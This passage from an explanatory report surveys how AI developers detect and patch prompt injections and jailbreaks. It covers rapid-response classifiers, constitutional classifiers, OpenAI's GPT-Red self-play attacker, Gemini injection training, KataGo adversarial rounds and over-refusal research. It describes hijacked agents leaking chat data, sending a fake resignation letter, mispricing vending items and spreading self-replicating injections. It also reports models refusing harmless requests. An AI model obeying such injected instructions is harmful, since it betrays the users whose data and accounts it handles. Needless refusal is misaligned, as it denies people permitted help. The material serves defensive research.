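Developers have published durations for only a few of these stages, and detection is the hardest to measure because an attacker can use an exploit quietly. But Fortune (2025) reported that several people had used social media to post working prompt injections against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent. Monitoring can also catch attackers while they are still experimenting. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Towards the end, the institute's testers set off many moderation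 flags before they found an attack that worked on the whole system. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost their account. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published an average time from first use to detection.

The time from a report to a fix is better documented, at least for individual cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that hijacked the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported another flaw in ChatGPT Agent on August 4, 2025. OpenAI confirmed it that day and patched it within two weeks. Both cases involved ordinary software weaknesses, and OpenAI has not said that it retrained a model for either, so they are poor guides to how long a curation cycle takes.

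Once an attack is reported, someone has to turn it into usable examples. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the assistant in Gmail and Docs. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it, classify its technique and assign it to a team. A program then generates variants, and the team keeps some out of training for testing. Gavish reports that the new workflow raised synthetic data output by 75%, but does not say how long any step takes.

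Neither OpenAI nor Google says how long the retraining itself takes. The computation can be short, since the Olmo 3 team completed four fine-tuning runs in parallel in 36 hours. A fix that had to go into pretraining would usually wait for the next model.

Regression tests check that the retrained system has not become worse at things it used to do well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives one published figure for how long such testing takes. A new safety filter at Anthropic ran in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, judging real traffic without blocking anything, so the researchers could count how many requests it would have refused. A month may be reasonable for a new system, but if every update needed a test that long, no exploit that depended on an update could be closed within a week.

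The release stage is just as poorly documented. Gavish says that Google can change fixed rules, such as which web addresses the assistant may open, faster than it can update a model, but does not say how long either takes.

### Reported in June, working in August

An exploit can stay open long after it is reported. For example, the security company Adversa AI found that instructions hidden in a web page could make Grok, xAI's assistant, leak a user's chat data when the user asked for a summary of the page. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Adversa reported this to xAI on June 3, 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa raised the issue again on August 4 and 10.

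The attack still worked on August 20, 78 days after the first report, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). By then, other attackers had learned of the weakness from the press coverage. If every exploit stayed open that long and two new ones appeared each month, about five would be open at any time.

The delay came after detection and reporting, but it is unclear which later stage held up the repair, because the dates come from Adversa AI and xAI has not explained the delay. xAI may not have needed new training data, since Adversa AI recommends a fix in the software around the model, including checks on the model's use of tools. Even a developer with a very fast training pipeline can leave an exploit open for months if nobody prioritizes the repair.

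### Turning one example into a thousand

Collecting enough examples of a new attack could take weeks if the developer had to wait for more people to use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single example is enough. They proposed that developers also get better at repairing defences after they are broken, because people had publicly broken even strong new ones within hours of release.

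Researchers gave a language model one successful attack from each of six jailbreak techniques. They asked it to summarise the approach, then write similar attacks for other harmful requests, which produced 1,000 attempts per technique. They used these attempts in five defences for three models, the largest of which was GPT-4o.

The best defence was an input classifier, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with 8 billion parameters on the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless prompts. On new attacks that used the same techniques, the attack success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 240. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on variations that the classifier had not been trained on, such as attacks with more steps or a different code for disguising the request.

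The generated examples accounted for much of the gain. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test when the researchers repeated the single observed attack, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated variants per technique. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently. Another defence used a language model to write text-matching rules. With one example per technique, these rules reduced the attack success rate on the same techniques more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on variations of them.

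Peng and colleagues adjusted the classifier's threshold to hold the refusal rate steady, so the improvement did not come from simply blocking more prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the harmless test prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that also supplied harmless prompts for the classifier's training. This overlap probably made the result look better. The test also used only 100 harmful requests per technique, so very few attacks can have succeeded after a 240-fold reduction, which makes the exact factor uncertain.

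The experiment measured how few examples a defence needs, but not how many hours the response takes. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, even if too late to stop it. They prepared the attack variations in advance and did not adapt them to the defence. They warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks to exploit it.

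### Why a filter is faster to repair

Retraining an input classifier shortens several stages of the cycle. The classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects, so training it takes less computing. Its only output is whether to let a prompt through, so the developer has to check that it catches attacks and accepts harmless prompts, but not whether the assistant has become worse at mathematics, programming or following instructions. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the old classifier without changing the assistant.

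The classifier leaves the main model as vulnerable as before, so an attack that gets past the classifier can still succeed. Anyone who runs a copy of the model without the classifier has no protection. An input classifier that checks only the user's prompt also misses instructions in a web page that an agent opens halfway through a task. The developer can save the examples for the next round of fine-tuning and use the classifier to protect users until then.

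The value of a quick repair also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues note that a quick repair works best if an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer can step in before most of the harm occurs. It offers little protection if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

### Filters trained from written rules

Rapid response needs at least one observed attack, but Anthropic developed filters that can be built from a description of what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" of rules describing harmful and permissible content. They used it to generate synthetic training data, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check the model's output as it was generated. When a new threat emerges, the developer can change the rules, generate new data and retrain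 the classifiers.

New rules do not help if the classifier lacks the information it needs. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past these filters. One spread a harmful request across a longer, harmless-looking text. The other made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The output classifier never received the prompt, and more training data could not have supplied that missing context for those answers.

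The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. But the loss varied so much that the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers fixed this by giving one classifier both the prompt and the answer. It needed no special training, because a classifier trained to check prompts also worked well on whole exchanges. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they then built versions that needed less. The production version uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal states, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the shadow deployment, it would have refused 0.05% of real requests, compared with 0.38% for the original 2025 system.

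Paid red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts high-risk flaws, which are attacks that got the system to answer more than five of these questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
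| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one flaw or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments during testing.

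Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version to find that one flaw. Ziegler and colleagues also measured their story filter by red-teaming time per failure, but the estimate here is very rough because it rests on a single failure. Better filters of this kind reduce $\lambda$, the rate at which attackers find exploits, whereas faster patching reduces $W$.

None of the paid red-teamers found an attack that made the third system in the table answer all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme therefore measures what its own participants can find, and a more determined attacker may find exploits sooner.

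### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

Browser agents need a different response because they may encounter a prompt injection in any email, document or web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker searches for injections that hijack the agent in simulation, and OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed.

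In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI used this exploit to strengthen the agent's defences. It also used records of such attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. By December 22, 2025, it had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users in response to a class of attacks found in its own tests.

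If OpenAI finds and fixes an exploit before any attacker finds it, that exploit is never open in the simple model. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor outside reports. This is promising, but an attacker who had already found those strategies would have had good reason to keep them secret.

OpenAI's account shows that a developer can put adversarial training into a product through repeated updates, but OpenAI did not publish how long the cycle took, how many attacks it covered or how far the attack success rate fell. OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years.

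### Does faster patching narrow the coverage gap?

A fast patch shortens the time one exploit stays open, but it narrows the coverage gap only to the extent that it also blocks attacks nobody has tried yet. For example, the security company Radware discovered a flaw that leaked data from ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reported the repair. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI had restricted how the agent could construct web addresses, but Radware found a variation that the restriction still allowed. OpenAI then limited which links from emails the agent could open. A faster first patch would have closed the first leak sooner but would not have prevented the second.

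In the illustrative model, broader patches reduce the rate of new exploits. Suppose attackers discover a new technique every two months and each technique has four variations, which makes two exploits a month. Patches that each block only one variation leave that rate unchanged, but patches that block the whole technique as soon as its first variation appears reduce it to 0.5 a month.

| | Each open for four months | Each open for a quarter of a month |
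|---|---|---|
| Patch blocks one variation | 8 open | 0.5 open |
| Patch blocks the whole technique | 2 open | 0.125 open |

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a patch can cover much of a technique, since a classifier trained on one example also stopped most of the variations. But the classifier had seen an example of every technique in the test, so the experiment didn't test it on entirely new ones. Generating a thousand variants of one technique also doesn't fix the shortage of different techniques that He and colleagues found in automated collections.

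Shortening each opening is still worthwhile when the gap stays the same size, because attackers have to work harder to keep their access. If an exploit takes 30 hours to find and works for four months, the attacker spends about 15 minutes searching per day of access. That rises to about four hours if the exploit works for only about a week, which may be enough to deter someone who wants steady access for spam or fraud. An attacker who needs only one answer, or one email from a hijacked agent, still has to search for only the original 30 hours.

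## Can automated attackers find the failures first?

To find a model's failures before outsiders do, a developer needs a tester at least as resourceful as real attackers. MART alternated between training an attacker model and training its target. In self-play, an attacker model and one or more defender models train at the same time, and each side earns rewards for beating the other. The developer then uses the attacker to produce training data for the next model.

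### Rewards for the attacker and the defender

For prompt injections, the two rewards look like this in simplified form:

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=v\,h\qquad\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=(1-h)\,c$$

All three symbols are 0 or 1. The attack is valid if $v=1$, meaning it changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender was hijacked if $h=1$, and it completed the user's task if $c=1$. A defender that abandons the task whenever it sees something suspicious has $h=0$ and $c=0$ and earns nothing, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

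Computing $h$ automatically used to be a serious obstacle. The goal of an injection can be anything the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language, so no single grader can recognise every success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed this by automatically generating rewards for different attack goals.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

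OpenAI has since used self-play on a much larger scale to build GPT-Red, an attacker model that it keeps for internal use. It announced the model in July 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The training is described by its developers, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a technical paper. One round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, an attack goal such as leaking private data, and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email.
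2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Programs and language models check that it follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

The researchers built most of the environments from tasks they already used to train ordinary skills, including web browsing, email and calendar access, programming and tasks with images. In a smaller set of jailbreak environments, GPT-Red gets a higher reward the closer the defender's answer is to a maximally harmful one. An attack does not count if it already contains the forbidden content and GPT-Red only asks for something like a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

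GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Early trials with one defender often failed because the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. He and colleagues found a similar problem with two other automated attackers. Training against many defenders helped. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine different models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

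A smaller controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence for self-play itself. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on held-out tests, and its robustness improved fastest. In the 20-round study with human attackers, updating the target had likewise improved the training data.

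### What the attacker found

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their attack goals. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better when it could test drafts. The human figure is an average, so it does not measure how many scenarios the best competitors could have solved with the same number of tries. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, since people may think of kinds of attack it would never produce.

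GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the result.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had written prompt injections that made simulated agents copy the injections into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks. Developers hope for finds like this from an automated attacker because they can start training against an attack before anyone has reported it in real use.

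However, GPT-Red can only find failures that its environments allow. For injections, it is allowed to change only one tool response or a limited set of files, so it would miss an attack that depends on two separate tool responses, no matter how capable it became.

### How much more robust was GPT-5.6?

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It had used earlier versions of the attacker for several previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 failed in different tests.

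| Test | Relation to the training data | Share of attacks on which the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Attack class found by an early GPT-Red | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Same attacker, new scenarios | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, new datasets and programming tasks | Held out in different ways | 11% to almost 50% |
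| Human attacks from the competition | Different attackers, static attacks | 0% |

The 0.05% figure is the least useful for predicting how the model will do against other attackers, because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. The human attackers were a separate source, but they wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise the ones that failed.

For the fourth row, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all programming tasks with tools. The model resisted 50% to 89% of these unseen attacks, which is evidence that the training carried over but is far from the near-perfect result in the first row. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers chose many of these attacks for their strength and grading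 errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

OpenAI reports that attacks imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger version of the new model. The paper's figures for a set of these attacks are 94.8% and 4.1%. But the models differ in much more than the attacks in their training data, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, so the smaller self-play experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI also produced all of these figures itself.

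Progress on jailbreaks is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, reports that the new version of Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still changing the test. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, conversations and images than on text injections, which may explain why the large gains did not appear here. The update scored 100% on known injections in connected services such as email, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already done the same, so that test could no longer show an improvement.

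OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, with fewer unnecessary refusals. In its discussion of alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### When 0.05% is still a lot

An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has a 0.05% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

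$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 39\%$$

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a higher, more relevant success rate of about 3.8% for stronger injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 tries and a 98% chance after 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, the chance of at least one success was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, according to SuperAlign, a blog that reproduces the figures. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached 98% after only 20. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. None of the 200 attempts against a more restricted programming agent succeeded, even without safeguards.

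One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that there are $N$ scenarios and that an attempt on scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The average chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts on the same scenario is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^K\Big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^K$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. In an extreme case, an average of 0.05% could mean that one scenario in 2,000 always fails and the rest never do. Repeating an attack on one randomly chosen scenario would then be pointless, but an attacker who tried 1,000 of those 2,000 scenarios would have a 50% chance of finding the weak one. The inequality also assumes that $p_i$ stays constant. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may do better than the independent calculation predicts.

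The expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If an attacker sends an injection to a million inboxes and each has a 0.05% chance of producing a hijacked agent, the attacker will hijack 500 agents on average. Filters and monitoring around the model should lower that number, but a rate that looks negligible for one user can still be worthwhile for an attacker.

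### An 18% failure rate that was too optimistic

Adaptive attackers have broken many published defences. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections, it measured how far a static test can mislead a developer. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the assistant a conversation containing private data, such as a passport number, then had it read an email or calendar entry with an injection. The attack counted as a success only if the assistant called a tool that would send the data to the attacker.

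The attacker cannot see the conversation in advance and therefore needs one injection that works in as many conversations as possible:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[S(u,d,x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the injection, $u$ is the conversation with the user's request, and $d$ is the private data. $S$ is 1 if the assistant sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Automated searches approximated this maximum using fictional conversations. They could find a highly successful injection for less than $10 against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

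The researchers gave successful injections to another program as examples, and it wrote many thousands more. To get target responses, they added a warning to the prompt and ran the model again. They kept the answers that ignored the injection and completed the user's request. This kept the targets close to the model's own style, which also mattered in *Meta-SecAlign*. The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 on the results with supervised fine-tuning, and also used reinforcement learning.

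They first tested the new model on 1,799 stored prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate per prompt fell from 92% to 18%, even though the adversarial training had not included the tools in the test. Then they reran the searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best injection from each search succeeded.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
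|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | Branching rewrites | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, included in training | Rewrites guided by a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, included in training | Random added tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, held out | Branching rewrites | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, held out | Rewrites guided by a critic model | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, held out | Random added tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

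The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, so the training seems to have helped. But an attacker can choose the best method, and the best one still worked almost every time with the calendar. The search that reached 94.6% on the newer model used 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 used for the equivalent attack on Gemini 2.0.

Gemini 2.5 also follows instructions better than its predecessor, which may have made it easier to hijack and hidden some of the training's benefit. But the researchers used the same search methods to produce the training data and to test the model. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against unknown methods is impossible to quantify.

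An adaptive test can also underestimate the danger. In earlier experiments with eight other defences and three search methods, attacks prepared without the defence in place did better than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 cases. A defence may hinder the search for attacks without removing the weakness, so developers should run both kinds of test.

Combining the new training with a warning in the prompt worked much better in the calendar scenario. When the researchers added a warning telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private data, the success rate of branching rewrites fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which didn't have the new training. The warning may also stop the assistant from sharing data when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect it would work less well against more complex attacks.

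### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

More rounds of training might eventually exhaust the available attacks. The board game Go is a good place to test this because the legal moves and the winning condition are exact, and the best programs play far better than people. Developers of language models have none of these advantages. Yet even in Go, earlier researchers had found a weak strategy that beats top programs by leading them to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. Amateur players can easily learn to defend against it.

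*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. About 18% of the program's training games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were against itself. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network.

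Each defence then faced newly trained attackers. The results depend on how much the program searches before a move, measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
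| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4% | 4,096 | under 5% |
| Different network | 78% | 65,536 | – |

Repeated training did protect the program. After each round, it won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, given enough search, and it also beat all the earlier ones. The separately trained attacker rarely won when the program could search for longer. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at the highest search level, where the program should have been hardest to beat.

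Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy. People see little difference between the variations and counter them all equally easily, but the Go program had to learn each one almost separately. Training data can therefore include a known technique and still leave gaps in the coverage of its variations. This result is less encouraging than the rapid-response experiment, in which a classifier trained on one example of a technique also blocked most variations. But those variations were written in advance, whereas the Go attackers trained against the finished defence.

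During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough, but only if someone finds a faster way to produce them. They also suspect that ordinary self-play contributes to the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions where it fails. GPT-Red's many defenders partly address this problem, but nobody has tested whether they solve it.

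The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of the program. The separately trained attacker used about 1,400 GPU-days of computing. A company that offers a model online can make this kind of training harder by limiting the number of attempts and suspending suspicious accounts. These measures do not apply if attackers can download the model.

### Does defence get cheaper as models grow?

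Attackers and defenders can both increase their effort, so it matters how much more effort an attack takes after each additional unit of defensive training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured this for language models of different sizes. Without safety training, a larger model was not reliably more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to improve, and they often better resisted a kind of attack they had not trained on.

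The study plots the attacker's compute $A$ against the defender's training compute $D$ at a fixed attack success rate. On logarithmic scales, the curves have a slope below one, which corresponds roughly to

$$A=c\,D^{\,b},\qquad b<1$$

If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker has to multiply its own by only $2^b$ to succeed as often as before. With an illustrative value of $b=0.5$, the attacker needs only ten times as much compute to offset a hundredfold increase in the defender's, and it succeeds more often if both sides double their compute.

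Model size changes $c$. At the same level of defensive training, a larger model takes more compute to attack. Attacking costs more than defending when $A>D$, which in this formula means

$$D<c^{\,1/(1-b)}$$

With $b=0.5$, the limit is $c^2$, so if a larger model doubles $c$, the defender keeps the advantage through up to four times as much training. If the trend continued, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. But the study found this trend only within the range of sizes it tested, and its clearest example is a spam-detection task with a single correct answer. It also measured the compute needed to run known attack methods for longer. An attacker who discovers a better method can get the same success rate with less compute, which amounts to lowering $c$.

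## What are the side effects, and can failures be hidden?

Training on more attacks can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The most visible side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Training may also make a failure harder to find without removing it.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal follows from the way models learn. Suppose that the word "kill" appears in 60 harmful requests in the training data, each paired with a refusal, and in three harmless ones, each paired with an answer. A model that used only this word to decide would minimise its loss by refusing with probability

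$$r=\frac{n_{\text{harmful}}}{n_{\text{harmful}}+n_{\text{harmless}}}=\frac{60}{63}\approx 95\%$$

This shortcut is rarely wrong in training, so training does little to make the model use the rest of the sentence, and the model may refuse to explain how to kill weeds. If the developer adds 57 harmless requests containing the word, $r$ falls to 50% and the word alone no longer predicts whether a request is harmful. The harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak do the same for role-play.

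Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request from Anthropic's public red-teaming data with a response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples made the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

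The grammatical form of the examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten the harmful questions as instructions, and when they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. This failure probably has the same cause as over-refusal, because a model that refuses based on a request's form will refuse some harmless requests and fail to refuse harmful ones in other forms.

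The 50 harmless questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that differ from them by only a few words. For example, a harmless prompt about killing a Python process becomes a harmful one about killing a person. The table shows how models of that time responded to the harmless prompts. The researchers judged the responses by hand. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

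| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about safe contexts, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft. It usually recognised the context and refused anyway. Without a system prompt, Mistral hardly ever refused, but it also complied with the most harmful prompts. Mistral over-refused when given a safety prompt, which shows that a developer can cause over-refusal without any training.

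Newer models still over-refuse. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that over-refusal usually grows as training makes a model safer, which matches what Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together because a developer can easily lower one by raising the other.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that correct labels do not prevent over-refusal. It describes remedies that change the training, for instance by adding an earlier stage that sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and remedies that adjust the model's internal states while it writes. *Addition by Subtraction* tries to spread safety behaviour more widely through the network. With this method, over-refusal rose slightly on Gemma-2-2B-IT but stayed the same or fell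 slightly on the other models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An increase in over-refusal therefore seems avoidable, at least on small models.

### Rewarding a safe answer over a bare refusal

Refusing is a crude response when the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI's o3 model answered a technically phrased question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward in reinforcement learning to

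$$r=h\,s$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A detailed harmful answer earns nothing because $s=0$, while a bare refusal earns little because $h$ is low. The model can earn more by giving general information that the policy allows, or by explaining its refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research towards such answers.

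To isolate the effect of the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new reward was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe otherwise. It was also slightly more helpful on harmless prompts, where over-refusal would appear, and much more helpful on malicious ones.

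Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and related subjects. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

The automated helpfulness scores favour the new method partly by design, because they give bare refusals the lowest mark and give credit for the alternatives that the new reward encourages. Safety also fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and results on prompts from ordinary users are weak evidence about deliberate jailbreaks.

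GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, automated graders judged 14.7% of its unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that this is unavoidable for some problems. In its example, each point has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The first coordinate equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$. Each of the other $d$ coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is about $3/\sqrt d$. Any one of these $d$ coordinates reveals almost nothing about the label, but the sign of their average matches $y$ more than 99% of the time.

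An attacker who may shift every coordinate by $2\eta$, a tiny amount when $d$ is large, can make all the weak coordinates look as if they came from the other class. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. One that aims higher becomes fragile:

$$\text{ordinary accuracy}\ge 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

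An ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits accuracy under attack to 19%. The attack makes 95% of positive points look exactly like ordinary negative points whose first coordinate is wrong. Only 5% of negatives look like this, so a classifier with a 1% error rate in each class can call at most a fifth of those negatives positive. It then gets at most a fifth of these attacked positives right, which gives the limit of $0.95\times0.2=0.19$.

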